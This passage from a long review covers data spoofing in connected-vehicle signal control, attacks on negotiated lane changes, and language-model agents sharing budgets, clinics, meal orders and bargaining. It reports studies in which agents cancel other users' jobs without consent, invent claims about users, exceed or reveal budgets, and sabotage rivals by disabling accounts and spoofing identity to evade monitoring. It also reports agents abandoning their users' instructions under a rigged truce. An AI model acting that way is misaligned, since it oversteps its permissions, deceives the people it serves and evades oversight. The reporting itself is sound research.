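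In *Detecting Data Spoofing in Connected Vehicle based Intelligent Traffic Signal Control*, Shen, Wan and colleagues later tested the sensor idea against both kinds of false report. Roadside cameras cover about 100 metres, but radio messages travel 300 metres or more, so an attacker can report a position outside the cameras' range. The detector therefore starts with the vehicles in camera view and works outwards, using a model of how drivers follow one another to estimate where the next vehicle should be. It then removes the most suspicious vehicles one at a time and recalculates the signal plan to check whether that vehicle is causing the delay. The detector can wait a few seconds for more camera footage because the congestion takes about 18 minutes to build up.

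In simulation, this detector caught at least 95% of the attacks, with a false-alarm rate of up to 7%. When every vehicle had a radio, it made no errors. It is unclear whether I-SIG's developers have changed the planning software itself.

### Vehicles that negotiate directly

Vehicles changing lanes on a motorway have no signal or intersection manager to coordinate them. SAE J3186, a standard from the engineering body SAE International, lets them agree on manoeuvres with each other. *V2X Misbehavior in Maneuver Sharing and Coordination Service* (Monteuuis, Petit and colleagues, 2022) describes how it works.

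Suppose the taxi is trying to move into the next lane, but the van is in the way. The taxi sends a request that sets out what each vehicle would do and when. Every vehicle involved answers yes or no. One refusal ends the negotiation, and the manoeuvre starts only if all agree. While it is under way, any vehicle can cancel, for instance because of a flat tyre. The manoeuvre is complete when each vehicle has confirmed doing its part. Ambulances and police cars follow a separate procedure without negotiation.

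Monteuuis and colleagues at the chipmaker Qualcomm identified 16 ways to attack this procedure. They scored each attack on how easy it is to repeat, how much harm it does and how hard it is to detect. The overall risk was usually the rating that appeared at least twice. They rated eight attacks high risk, one medium and seven low. Five of the eight high-risk attacks are easy to detect, such as a request to drive at 200 km/h where the limit is 130, but were rated high because they are easy to repeat and harmful.

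In one attack, a vehicle makes separate agreements with the taxi and the van that would put both in the same place at the same time. Each agreement looks safe by itself. An intersection manager would detect the conflict because it keeps all reservations in one table, but under J3186 there may be no participant that sees both agreements. Monteuuis and colleagues suggest that vehicles check each request for overlapping movements. This check would catch a conflict within one request, but not one between two requests unless the taxi and the van overheard each other's negotiations.

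A vehicle can also block others by refusing every request. The researchers propose counting how often it refuses within a short time, such as five seconds, or how often it refuses the same requester. But a heavily loaded lorry may have good reasons not to brake. The procedure also includes no payment or credit for giving way, so a vehicle that puts its own travel time first will refuse too. Silence is even harder to interpret, because a vehicle that doesn't answer may not have received the request.

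Agreed manoeuvres often fail even when every vehicle is honest. In *Importance of Intent-Sharing for V2X-based Maneuver Coordination*, Molina-Masegosa, Avedisov and colleagues (2025) simulated motorway traffic in which cars asked others to slow down slightly so that they could change lanes. Almost every request led to an agreement, but many of the manoeuvres then failed because the traffic didn't move as the cars had predicted. When cars assumed that their neighbours would keep a constant speed, 57% of manoeuvres succeeded in lighter traffic and 41% in heavier traffic. When cars knew their neighbours' planned paths, success rose to 85% and 79%.

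Real success rates would probably be lower. The simulation prevented cars within 500 metres of each other from negotiating separately, so they never competed for the same partner. It also calculated the planned paths with the same model that moved the cars, which made the plans unusually accurate. In real traffic, a vehicle can also lie about its planned path. Nobody can check the path in advance, and departing from it does not prove a lie, because the car may have met an obstacle.

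The standards don't specify how a vehicle should choose whom to ask. In *Multi-Target Maneuver Coordinations* (Molina-Masegosa, Avedisov and colleagues, 2026), a car that can't safely get a gap from the vehicle just behind it in the next lane considers the one after that. Between 20% and 30% of negotiations were then with this second vehicle. The success rate of manoeuvres stayed about the same, so the total number of successful lane changes rose. Having a second option might also help against a vehicle that refuses everything, but the researchers didn't test this. In their version of the protocol, a car refuses by continuing its usual broadcasts, without giving a reason, so a car busy with another manoeuvre looks the same as an obstructive one.

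### Checking whether a message is true

Finding false messages from vehicles with valid credentials is called misbehaviour detection. Van der Heijden, Dietzel and colleagues (2018), in *Survey on Misbehavior Detection in Cooperative Intelligent Transportation Systems*, define the task as deciding whether a message reflects the real world. In one of their examples, a driver reports a traffic jam that doesn't exist so that other drivers will take a different route and leave the road clear.

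The simplest checks test whether a message is physically plausible. A car that reports two positions 60 metres apart within a tenth of a second would have to be travelling at 600 metres per second. A map can also expose a car that claims to be in a lane that doesn't exist. These checks catch faults and careless lies, but they miss a false path that is smooth and legal.

To catch that liar, the protocol needs independent evidence from sensors or other vehicles. Ahmad, Sabouni and colleagues (2023), in *Trust-Aware Resilient Control and Coordination of Connected and Automated Vehicles*, describe an intersection coordinator that combines both kinds of check. It works out which vehicles should be able to see a given car and whether they report seeing it. It also checks whether the car's starting position makes sense, whether its movements obey the laws of motion and whether it follows the intersection's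 rules. The results determine a trust score between 0 and 1,

*τ* = *R* / (*R* + *P* + *h*),

where *R* is the evidence in the car's favour, *P* is the evidence against it, and *h* is a constant that keeps the score low until there is enough evidence. Older evidence counts for less, and a witness with a low trust score carries less weight.

Suppose the van has built up 9 units of favourable evidence and *h* is 1, so its score is 9/10, or 0.9. If it then fails a check that adds 9 units of unfavourable evidence, its score drops to 9/19, or about 0.47. Ahmad and colleagues give violations much more weight than good behaviour, so that a vehicle can't easily make up for a serious lie with a few honest messages.

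Instead of excluding a car with a low score, the coordinator can tell the car behind to keep a safe distance both from the suspicious car and from the nearest trusted car further ahead. The car behind then stays safe whether or not the suspicious car exists. An honest driver who is wrongly suspected loses little.

Checking a vehicle's messages against its neighbours' observations depends on having enough honest neighbours. *CATS* (2025) presents a system that compares several vehicles' observations of the same object and follows the majority. In simulations of Berlin and Boston, it missed fewer false messages and raised fewer false alarms than an older reputation system, largely because of these comparisons. But no other vehicle can check the reports of a car alone on a country road, and an attacker with many identities could outvote the honest vehicles nearby.

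Honest vehicles also send wrong data. *GNSS Spoofing Detection Based on Opportunistic Position Information* (2025) found in its tests that genuine satellite positions were mostly 3 to 10 metres off, so it counted a position as false only if the error was more than 10 metres. Since a motorway lane is less than 4 metres wide, a check with that much tolerance can't reliably tell which lane a car is in, but a stricter check would wrongly flag many honest vehicles.

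Somebody else may also have deceived the sender. In *GNSS Spoofing Threat for V2X communications* (Jiménez and Arquero-Gallego, 2026), faked satellite signals gave real V2X equipment false positions. The attack degraded the service and went undetected. A car in this situation signs and broadcasts a false position with no sign that it is wrong. Revoking the car's certificates would stop the false messages, but it would also penalize the victim of the attack.

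A false message can also influence vehicles indirectly, through accurate messages from other vehicles. In *Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions*, Gaber, Wahid and colleagues (2026) simulated 1,870 vehicles, 20% of which sent false data of 76 kinds. In one recorded case, a car changed its movement because of a false message and accurately broadcast the change, which then influenced another car. A detector would find nothing wrong with the second message. The researchers switched off the simulator's usual safe-speed check while cars were acting on messages, so the results show how false information can spread but don't indicate how often real cars would crash.

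### Why most suspects may be honest

When a vehicle detects a false message, it can send the evidence to an authority, which can investigate and revoke the sender's certificates. But if few vehicles send false data, even an accurate detector will mostly flag honest ones.

Suppose 1% of 10,000 vehicles lie, and a detector catches 95% of liars and wrongly flags 2% of honest vehicles. It catches 95 of the 100 liars, but it also flags 198 of the 9,900 honest vehicles. Of the 293 vehicles it flags, only 95 are liars, or about 32%. In general, the share of flagged vehicles that are really lying is

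*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*),

where *p* is the share of vehicles that lie, *d* is the share of liars that the detector catches, and *f* is the share of honest vehicles that it flags. The table shows this result for a detector that catches 95% of liars.

| Vehicles that lie | False alarms 0.2% | False alarms 2% | False alarms 7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 99% | 92% | 77% |
| 1% | 83% | 32% | 12% |
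| 0.1% | 32% | 5% | 1% |

The left column roughly matches the Sybil detector by Xu and colleagues, and the right column matches the highest false-alarm rate that Shen and colleagues report. When liars are rare, reducing false alarms raises the share of alarms that are correct far more than catching the last few liars does. With 1% liars and 2% false alarms, catching every liar would raise that share only from 32% to 34%.

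Test data can hide this problem because they contain so many attacks. *FedSecureFormer* (2025) lists how many examples of each type it used from VeReMi-Extension, the simulated dataset that Xu and colleagues also used. About 42% of these examples are attacks. On these data, 97% of the alarms from the detector in the example would be correct, compared with only about a third in traffic where 1% of vehicles send false data.

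Requiring a second alarm helps if the two checks make independent mistakes. Two such checks would both flag about 90 of the 100 liars and only 4 of the 9,900 honest vehicles, so 96% of the vehicles flagged by both would be lying. A camera and a physical plausibility check might be close to independent. Repeating the same check wouldn't help in this way, because a car with a faulty satellite receiver could fail it every time. Reports from several neighbours may also share a mistake. *CATS* simulates faulty vehicles that misunderstand their surroundings and vote against everyone else.

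How much certainty is needed depends on the action being considered. An authority can take its time before it revokes a certificate, but a car that receives an emergency braking alert may have only a fraction of a second to decide whether to believe it. Medam (2026), in *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles*, points out that dropping a genuine alert can be as dangerous as believing a false one. Medam proposes, but hasn't tested, a design in which each car has 10 milliseconds to accept a message, drop it, set it aside or, when in doubt, pass it to a roadside computer, which would compare evidence from several vehicles within another 50 milliseconds.

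### Detectors when data are missing

Most studies give their detectors complete data, but buildings and large vehicles block signals and receivers lose messages. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Misbehavior Detection Under Partially Observable V2X Data*, Sedar and Kalalas (2026) tested a detector on simulated traffic with up to 20% of the data missing. The detector learns from rewards for correct decisions and penalties for errors, and it bases each decision on a series of messages and its own earlier decisions.

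With 20% of the data missing at random, the detector classified 92% of samples correctly when vehicles sending false data broadcast random positions, but only 82% when they kept broadcasting the same position. It still did better than XGBoost, a widely used method based on decision trees.

The detector also became highly vulnerable when attackers filled naturally occurring gaps in the data with false values. It performed better when attackers removed values from complete data, and its performance declined more gradually than XGBoost's. Training penalized the detector more for missing a vehicle sending false data than for wrongly flagging another. This makes sense for a collision warning, but it tends to produce more false alarms, which is a drawback if an authority uses the same detector to decide whom to investigate.

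### Equipment and standards in 2026

Checks that rely on neighbouring vehicles work best when most vehicles have radios. Chen and colleagues cite a US government estimate that equipping 95% of vehicles would take 25 to 30 years from the start of a requirement to put radios in new cars. The government had proposed such a requirement by the time of their study but withdrew the proposal in 2023. It is unclear how many vehicles and intersections had working V2X equipment in 2026.

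The equipment that does exist isn't all compatible. According to Medam, two types of radio still compete, one derived from Wi-Fi and the other from mobile phone networks. Both carry the same standard messages, but a car with only one type can't directly receive messages sent with the other. It therefore has fewer neighbours to negotiate with and fewer reports to check against each other.

Standards for negotiated manoeuvres are also unfinished. The United States, Europe and China have been developing separate versions, and as of 2026 SAE and ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, were still working on theirs. SAE's version allows vehicles to share their planned paths but doesn't require them to. ETSI has decided to let vehicles include their planned paths about once a second in the next release of its standard position message.

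Rules for detecting false data have developed more slowly than the messages they apply to. In 2022, Monteuuis and colleagues reviewed ETSI's draft standard for reporting misbehaviour. The draft covered false positions and false hazard warnings but left manoeuvre messages for a later version. They thought the report format was flexible enough to add checks for overlapping manoeuvres and repeated refusals. Some existing checks, such as the one for implausible speeds, should work for manoeuvre messages unchanged.

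## Language-model agents sharing one budget, calendar or queue

When people's agents share a computing budget or a restaurant order, there is often no central manager to divide it up. The agents have some tools, their users' instructions and perhaps a way to message each other. Paliskara and colleagues tested how well language models handle this in 77 scenarios, running each one with different arrangements of agents. In one arrangement, a single coordinator received every user's request. In another, each user had a separate agent, and the agents could message each other. A third, the silent team, also gave each user an agent but didn't let the agents message each other.

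The scenarios cover four environments. In 25 scenarios, researchers share an overnight token budget. In three, programmers share the computers that test code changes before a release. In 24, patients need urgent appointments at a fully booked clinic, and in the other 25, personal assistants arrange a group meal or trip. Paliskara and colleagues chose requests that current models can handle one at a time, so a team's low score points to poor coordination rather than a lack of skill. They used up to five models in each environment: Qwen3.8-max, two Claude models (Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) and two versions of GPT-5.6 (sol and terra).

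The table shows the results for the two Claude models, in per cent. The first two rows compare the value of the completed work with the best achievable value.

| What the users share | What counts as success | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, communicating team | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, communicating team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token budget | Value of finished jobs | 64 | 30 | 32 | 12 |
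| Test computers | Value of changes released | 92 | 81 | 93 | 78 |
| Clinic, all facts in one call | Urgent patient seen in time, displaced patient rebooked | 83 | 71 | 89 | 85 |
| Clinic, facts spread over several calls | Same | 85 | 70 | 60 | 45 |
| Group meal or trip | One user's specific request honoured | 88 | 44 | 75 | 37 |

Silent teams did far worse with the token budget, reaching 7% with Opus 5 and 2% with Sonnet 5, and they rarely honoured the user's request in the group orders. But the gap between the coordinator and the communicating team varies a lot, as do the reasons for it.

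### Agents that never act

In one budget scenario, four users have 92 jobs that need 288 million tokens, but the budget is 100 million. Nadia's 40 jobs provide evidence for a product launch decision on Monday. Viktor has ten jobs for a research paper, Omar has 40 routine checks, and Rosa has a two-stage job that can wait until Friday. The budget would cover all of Nadia's jobs and half of Viktor's.

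Every job starts automatically within the first 25 minutes, so the agents have to stop the other jobs early. The jobs need 15 hours, but if all of them run as planned, the tokens run out after little more than five. An agent that does nothing can therefore leave its own user without a finished job too.

As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of agents that ever took any action fell from 66% to 10% with Sonnet 5 and from 82% to 25% with GPT-5.6-sol. A statistical analysis linked the lower scores of larger teams to low participation, late starts and especially tokens used on jobs that never finished.

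Paliskara and colleagues then added a team lead, an extra agent with no jobs of its own, and told the other agents to accept its decisions. This raised the scores of Claude teams of every size by 13 to 57 percentage points. The lead helped both when it alone could change jobs and when it could only give advice. With an instruction to rank jobs strictly by value, teams of four and eight beat the coordinator. But the comparison isn't quite fair, because the lead's instructions also warned against equal shares, while the coordinator's ended with "Do your best for everyone."

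A lead can also make things worse. In the hardest release scenario, four code changes need 130 minutes on a single test computer, but the release is in 105 minutes. One change fixes a security hole, and the least important one corrects the formatting of some documentation examples. Without a lead, teams achieved 65% of the best possible value with Opus 5 and 55% with Sonnet 5. With a lead that had no further guidance, they achieved 38% and 44%.

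The scores rose to 95% and 96% when the lead and the agents knew the release manager's order of importance and the lead began by dropping the last change on the list. Opus 5 agents reached 97% with the list and no lead. Sonnet 5 agents without a lead reached only 67% with the list alone, but 95% when they were also told that the last change must be dropped. Each test had only four or five runs. The tests also depended on a release manager whose ranking everyone accepted, and programmers from rival companies might not have one.

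### Jobs cancelled without consent

The token budget's control tool lets any agent cancel or pause any user's job. On average, the GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or paused other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.59 times, and Opus 5 agents never did. For these figures, another language model judged whether the owner had agreed, and Paliskara and colleagues didn't compare its judgments with human ones.

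Runs with such takeovers usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without them, probably because stopping a routine job leaves tokens for an important one. A protocol that protects ownership by letting agents cancel only their own users' jobs also needs a rule for users whose agents don't respond, such as an automatic token limit. Otherwise, if Omar's agent never acts, nobody can stop his routine checks from using up the budget.

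### Facts that reach an agent but change nothing

The clinic scenarios test whether agents can combine what different callers tell them. In one, a 77-year-old man who takes the blood thinner warfarin calls one agent to move next week's blood test. His daughter later calls another agent about her inhaler and mentions that a dentist has put her father on an antibiotic. The antibiotic can interact with warfarin, so under the clinic's rules he needs the test today. The agents have to connect the two calls and free a slot by moving a patient with a routine appointment to another time.

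When each patient gave all the facts in one call, communicating teams came within four percentage points of the coordinator for three of the five models. When the facts were spread over several calls, teams trailed the coordinator by 8 points (Qwen3.8-max) to 36 points (GPT-5.6-sol).

Missing information explains only part of this. In 80% of the cases where Opus 5 teams failed a patient in the harder version, at least one agent had all the relevant facts by the end. Opus 5 agents often booked these patients on a later day, and Sonnet 5 agents mostly offered something else, such as a place on the waiting list. Silent teams, which exchanged no messages but could read shared patient notes, did at least as well as communicating teams with every model except GPT-5.6-terra. With Opus 5, silent teams succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 69.5% for communicating teams in the same set of runs.

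Groups of agents can fail to use what their members know even when they all want the same result. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes groups of four agents that had to choose, for example, which candidate to hire. The facts known to all four agents favoured the wrong option, but each agent had facts of its own that favoured the right one. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. Groups using Claude Mythos 5 were right about 85% of the time, and groups using other models only 17–36%.

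In the clinic, clear instructions fixed most of the problem. Paliskara and colleagues told every agent not to send urgent patients elsewhere, to act on information from other callers, and to book the appointment before ending the call. Success rose from 70.5% to 95.3% with Opus 5 and from 65.3% to 91.8% with Sonnet 5, above the coordinators' 84.3% and 74.2%. The coordinators didn't receive these instructions and might have improved too. But the original comparison may have favoured the coordinators, because the researchers had selected clinic scenarios that a single Sonnet 5 agent could handle well.

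### Messages unread at checkout

In one of the group meals, four colleagues share a delivery order with a $92 limit. Darius has coeliac disease, but he left a note asking the others not to spend the budget on certified gluten-free meals for him. He wrote that two gluten-free side dishes are enough and that the others should eat properly. An order that follows his note costs $91.90.

A user's agent can pass on a request and still be too late. The agent that controls the checkout sees new messages only after it finishes its current turn, and it may place the order during that turn. Across the 25 scenarios, the user's request had been sent to the agent that placed the order in 94–99% of completed runs, but it had arrived in time in only 47–67%. The final order met the request 56–68% of the time when it had arrived in time, compared with 19–36% when it hadn't.

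The most effective single repair was a check in the ordering software that blocks orders while the agent has unread messages. Paliskara and colleagues tested it by repeating runs that had failed. Without any changes, 45.5% of the repeated runs succeeded by chance with Opus 5 and 30.3% with Sonnet 5. With the check, 73.1% and 62.3% succeeded. Giving a lead agent sole control of the checkout made almost no difference, because a lead can also order before reading its messages.

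Written rules helped less than the software check. In new runs, agents received house rules to wait until everyone had ordered and to ask before changing another user's items. The share of orders that honoured the request rose from 44% to 58% with Opus 5 and from 37% to 61% with Sonnet 5, still well below the results with the coordinators. Agents kept making edits that went against the user's request, and more than 90% of such edits to another user's items came before that user's agent had sent any message.

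### Invented claims about users

Agents also made claims about users that nothing in their instructions, notes or messages supported. A language model that reviewed the transcripts found at least one such claim in 58% of team runs with Opus 5 and 53% with Sonnet 5. The house rules barely changed these rates. Other agents can't easily detect invented claims because they can't read the user's private notes. The study doesn't show that these claims caused the bad orders.

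A strategy-proof mechanism wouldn't solve this problem because it only removes the reason to lie. An agent may invent a food preference for no reason, and the mechanism would treat that claim like any other. A protocol could instead require agents to attach the user's own words to any claim about what the user needs. This would make invented claims easier to spot but also disclose more about the user.

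### Agents with incompatible instructions

Anthropic tested a case in which the users couldn't compromise, unlike those in the scenarios so far. Three agents running the same Claude model each had to convert the same Python program into a different programming language. None of them knew at first that the others existed.

With every model, the agents quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage each other. They disabled each other's accounts and wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down their rivals' programs. One Opus 4.6 agent planned to have its own program identify itself as a rival's so that the rival's monitoring software would leave it alone. This is spoofing by an agent with legitimate access, so checking credentials at the start wouldn't have prevented it.

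Anthropic ran the test 120 times per model, for four hours each time. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, meaning all three agents agreed on a way to stop. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended by force, with one agent locking the others out, or never settled. Runs with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models mostly settled within two hours. But the more capable agents weren't always peaceful. In some Mythos runs, one agent locked the others out and only later reversed this and agreed to a truce.

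A truce may not be what the users wanted either. Some Mythos 5 agents agreed to a performance contest between the three languages. The agent working in Rust looked for criteria that would seem neutral but were likely to favour Rust. Rust won, and the other two agents abandoned their users' instructions under an agreement no user had approved. In many other truces, the agents explained the conflict and asked a person to intervene, which leaves the decision with the principals.

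### Agents that respond alike

Agents can also get in each other's way without being hostile. In another Anthropic experiment, agents managed queues of jobs for a system with limited bandwidth and had no other way to coordinate. They set up programs that asked for access 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted only 117 jobs, about one for every 20,000 requests. Frequent requests may help an agent when the others ask less often, but not when every agent sends them. Limiting the number of requests per principal would prevent this, provided one principal couldn't pose as several.

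Agents that use the same model are especially likely to make the same choice. In an early version of one Anthropic test, 18 of 30 agents chose the same name for their branch of a software project.

This similarity is costly when agents need to spread out. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, had 50 GPT-5.4 mini agents choose repeatedly between two roads. If *n* of *N* drivers take a road, the trip takes

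20 + 80*n*/*N* minutes,

so an even split gives everybody a trip of 60 minutes. When a daily message named the road that had been less crowded the day before, the average trip took 64 minutes. The researchers then added a warning that many drivers would probably switch to that road and might congest it. The average rose to 95 minutes, because about 96% of the agents stayed on the other road.

With 47 agents on one road and three on the other, an agent on the crowded road could have cut its trip from 95 minutes to 26 by switching alone. This split isn't a Nash equilibrium, yet it lasted for all 100 rounds in every extended run. Each agent seems to have expected the others to switch, so hardly any did. A driver that could send such a warning would have had the faster road almost to itself without making a false report of a traffic jam.

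The warning's effect varied by model. It added only about 3 minutes with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 5 minutes with Gemini 3.5 Flash, while GPT-6 Luna agents, at the default reasoning setting, crowded onto one road even without it. Groups of 20 people averaged about 62 minutes with the warning. Some people consistently followed the tip and others avoided it, which may have helped balance the roads. In groups of 15 agents and five people, the people learned to take the road that the agents avoided. Their trips averaged 44 minutes, compared with 80 for the agents, so users who had delegated the choice would have been worse off.

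Giving a warning to only some agents can shorten trips. In groups of 20 agents, the average trip took 71 minutes when all of them received only the previous day's travel times, 95 minutes when all received the tip and warning instead, and 65 minutes when only five did.

### Why private signals help

The problem doesn't require a misleading forecast. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, gave agents correct information about two servers. In the final round, nine agents each had one unfinished job. Server A had recovered from a failure and could complete six jobs, while server B could complete two. If *m* agents choose A and *b* choose B, the number of completed jobs is

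min(*m*, 6) + min(*b*, 2).

Seven agents at A and two at B would complete eight jobs. But after seeing a record showing that A worked again, agents using four of the five models nearly all chose A, which left B idle and completed only about six jobs. Agents using the fifth model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, sent too many jobs to B and completed 4.9 jobs on average. Telling agents how many competitors remained didn't solve the problem in the two models tested.

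All nine agents received identical prompts, so each was equally likely to choose A. Even if that likelihood were set at its best value, about 74%, the group would complete only 7.4 jobs on average, because chance would often send too many or too few agents to A. If it were close to 100%, the group would complete six.

Giving each agent a different number can break this symmetry, even if nobody explains what the number is for. With GPT-6.1 Sol, different numbers raised the average number of completed jobs from 6.00 to 7.25, while giving all nine agents the same number lowered it to 5.12. In a related test, Sol never chose B when its number was below 0.7, but chose it two thirds of the time when the number was higher. Different numbers therefore split the agents between A and B, whereas a shared number pushed them all toward the same choice. The overall share of requests sent to A was almost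 the same in both cases.

Different numbers also helped Gemini, but Claude Haiku 5.5 did not use them until it had a rule for doing so. The rule sent agents with numbers below 0.22 to B and all others to A, and groups then completed about 7.5 jobs. The number of agents sent to B still varied by chance. To complete eight jobs every time, a protocol would have to fix in advance how many agents go to A and B, for example by ranking the agents and sending the last two to B.

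Agents' identifiers aren't a safe substitute for random numbers. *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) tested groups of four agents that each decided separately whether to take part in an activity, with a target of one third taking part. GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash tended to treat an identifier as a number and take part if it fell in the lowest third of the possible range. When all four agents had the same identifier, about 90% of groups chose unanimously, compared with about 20% expected from independent choices. Private random numbers brought the results close to those of independent choices.

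Agents can fail to spread out even when each has a different identifier. One common type of identifier begins with the time of its creation, so those created in the same millisecond start with the same digits. Agents given these identifiers took part more than 90% of the time instead of one third. A protocol that needs agents to spread out should therefore give each of them a fresh random number and a rule for using it.

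The format of shared information can also affect how agents coordinate. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize*, had agents move around a circle after reading descriptions of each other's positions. GPT agents synchronized when they read numerical summaries but not when they read histograms, while in one setting Claude agents did the opposite.

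### What a coordinator has to know

A coordinator avoids many of these problems because it makes a single plan. But in the comparison by Paliskara and colleagues, the coordinator also has information that separate users might not want to share. In the group meal, each team agent can read only its own user's notes, while the coordinator can read everyone's, including medical notes. With the token budget, the coordinator starts with one message that sets out all four users' jobs and priorities. The team agents have to find these out from each other, so part of the coordinator's advantage comes from information that somebody has already collected for it.

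*CalBench* (Zou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) measured how much agents reveal when each manages a private calendar. Groups of five agents arranged a series of meetings, moving existing appointments where necessary. A program that could see every calendar calculated the least disruptive schedule. Across the seven models tested, agents scheduled between 77% and 93% of their meetings.

When some appointments were harder to move than others, GPT-5.4 Mini revealed less than a third as much about its calendar as DeepSeek V4 Pro. It also caused about four times as much avoidable disruption and spread the burden less evenly. Zou and colleagues conclude that when agents reveal little, others can lack the information they need to divide the burden fairly. But Llama 4 Maverick revealed the least and had the lowest avoidable disruption, although the disruption measure excludes the 23% of meetings it failed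 to schedule.

A coordinator that has everyone's private information also has to keep it from the other users. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, tested 26 models, each as a single agent serving several people. The models often failed to follow a consistent order of authority when users gave conflicting instructions, and they revealed more private information as conversations went on. Some also set meeting times before collecting everyone's constraints. Yang and colleagues note that developers mostly train models to serve one user at a time, and that the interfaces they tested combine messages from different people under a single user role.

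Users may also disagree about what the coordinator should maximise. Paliskara and colleagues chose the value of each job themselves. Changing the values while keeping their order hardly affected how often the coordinator won, but separate companies might dispute the order itself. The strongest instruction to the team lead also described giving a user nothing as a "normal, defensible outcome". A company that repeatedly got nothing would have little reason to keep taking part unless it received something for yielding, such as credits to use another night.

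The users in these scenarios are also honest about what they need. Omar admits that his checks are routine, and Rosa volunteers that her job can wait until Friday. If they worked for competing companies, each would have a reason to call every job urgent.

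## Manipulation when language-model agents bargain

Suppose the van holds the earlier slot at the crossroads, and the taxi's agent offers to buy it. The slot is worth 60 cents to the taxi company, and giving it up would cost the van's company 20 cents, so both companies would benefit from any price in between. But neither agent knows the other company's figure. The taxi's agent can gain by pretending that the slot is worth little to its company, and the van's agent can gain by pretending that waiting would be expensive.

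If both figures were public, the road operator could set a price that leads to a trade exactly when one is worthwhile, as *Non-Excludable Bilateral Trade Between Groups* (2023) points out. But in 1983, the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that when the figures are private and the two sides' possible values overlap, no trading rule can be efficient, voluntary, truthful in equilibrium and free of subsidies all at once.

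### Why some good deals fail

Suppose each company thinks the other's figure is equally likely to be anything from zero to a dollar. VCG would make both agents report their figures honestly. The taxi would pay 20 cents, the trade's cost to the van, and the van would receive 60 cents, the trade's value to the taxi. Someone else would have to supply the 40-cent difference. Averaged over all possible pairs of figures, this subsidy is 16.7 cents per encounter, which equals the average net gain from the trades.

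No other efficient rule can avoid this cost. If honesty is an equilibrium, how a company's average profit changes with its private figure depends only on how often it trades at each figure. Every efficient rule therefore gives the companies the same average profits as VCG, apart from a fixed amount for each. The operator could recover the subsidy through a fixed entry fee, but a taxi company that values the slot at zero would refuse to pay it.

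Without a subsidy, the best rule lets the companies trade only when the slot is worth at least 25 cents more to the taxi than to the van. Sealed offers can achieve this. Each agent names a price, and if the taxi's price is at least as high as the van's, they trade at the midpoint. In one equilibrium, a taxi that values the slot at *b* dollars offers 2*b*/3 + 1/12, and a van with a cost of *s* dollars asks for 2*s*/3 + 1/4. In the example, the taxi offers about 48 cents, the van asks for about 38, and they trade at about 43. If the van's cost were 40 cents, it would ask for about 52 and the companies would not trade, even though a trade would gain them 20 cents in total.

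If *g* is the amount by which the taxi's value exceeds the van's cost, the average gain per encounter is

∫ *g*(1 − *g*) d*g*.

The integral from 0 to 1 is 1/6 of a dollar, the most any rule could achieve. The best rule gains only the part from 1/4 to 1, which is 9/64 of a dollar, or about 84% (27/32) of the possible gains. The companies trade in only 28% of encounters instead of 50%, but the trades they miss are those with the smallest gains.

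A fixed price of 50 cents is simpler. The companies trade if the taxi's agent reports that the slot is worth at least 50 cents and the van's agent reports that giving it up would cost no more than that. Neither agent can affect the price, so honesty is a dominant strategy. However, the rule captures only 75% of the possible gains.

### Stronger and weaker agents

In the sealed-offer equilibrium, asking for more means making fewer deals, but language models that bargain over several rounds don't always face this trade-off. Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, ran 15,000 negotiations among five frontier models. One model opened far above its cost and then made concessions. It got the largest share of the gains and closed the most deals. A cautious model that conceded quickly did worst on both measures when it was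 the buyer.

The researchers also trained two smaller models to bargain. Imitating example negotiations roughly doubled the models' share of the gains but reduced the number of deals. Reinforcement learning then restored the number of deals but lowered that share somewhat. The reward didn't distinguish between sensibly walking away and accepting a deal at a loss, so it encouraged agents to close deals whether or not their principals would want them.

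An agent's bargaining skill can greatly affect the price. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), Zhu, Sun and colleagues had agents negotiate over real electronic devices, vehicles and homes. The seller's agent knew an estimated wholesale cost, and the buyer's agent knew its user's budget. The researchers compared pairings of agents on 39 negotiations in which every pairing reached a deal, and the table shows some of those pairings.

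| Buyer's agent | Seller's agent | Average discount | Average payment, compared with the first row |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 6.1% | – |
| GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0% | 2.1% higher |
| Qwen2.5-14B | DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | 1.1% higher |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-3.5 | 17.4% | 14.1% lower |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-14B | 11.3% | 6.9% lower |

A weak agent cost sellers more than it cost buyers. The 14.1% that the paper describes as lost earnings is a fall in the price, so the seller's profit would fall by a larger percentage. If a house costs a seller $800,000 and would normally sell for $1 million, a 14.1% price cut removes about 70% of the profit. The average payment in the first row was $1.4 million, so the last column mostly reflects the most expensive properties.

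Some buyer agents also broke their users' rules by exceeding the budget. Qwen2.5-7B did so in 11.8% of cases and GPT-3.5 in 6.3%, while the lowest rates were below 1%. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes an agent with a $500 budget for an iPhone that agreed to pay $900. A payment program that rejects any amount above the budget would prevent this without relying on the model.

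An agent can overpay while staying within its budget. When sellers asked about the budget, many buyers' agents revealed it, despite instructions not to unless necessary. Some sellers then quoted a price close to the budget, and some buyers paid more than the normal retail price. Agents with large budgets also bargained less. Users might therefore do better to give an agent a limit based on what the item is worth to them than to tell it how much money they have.

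### A market among colleagues

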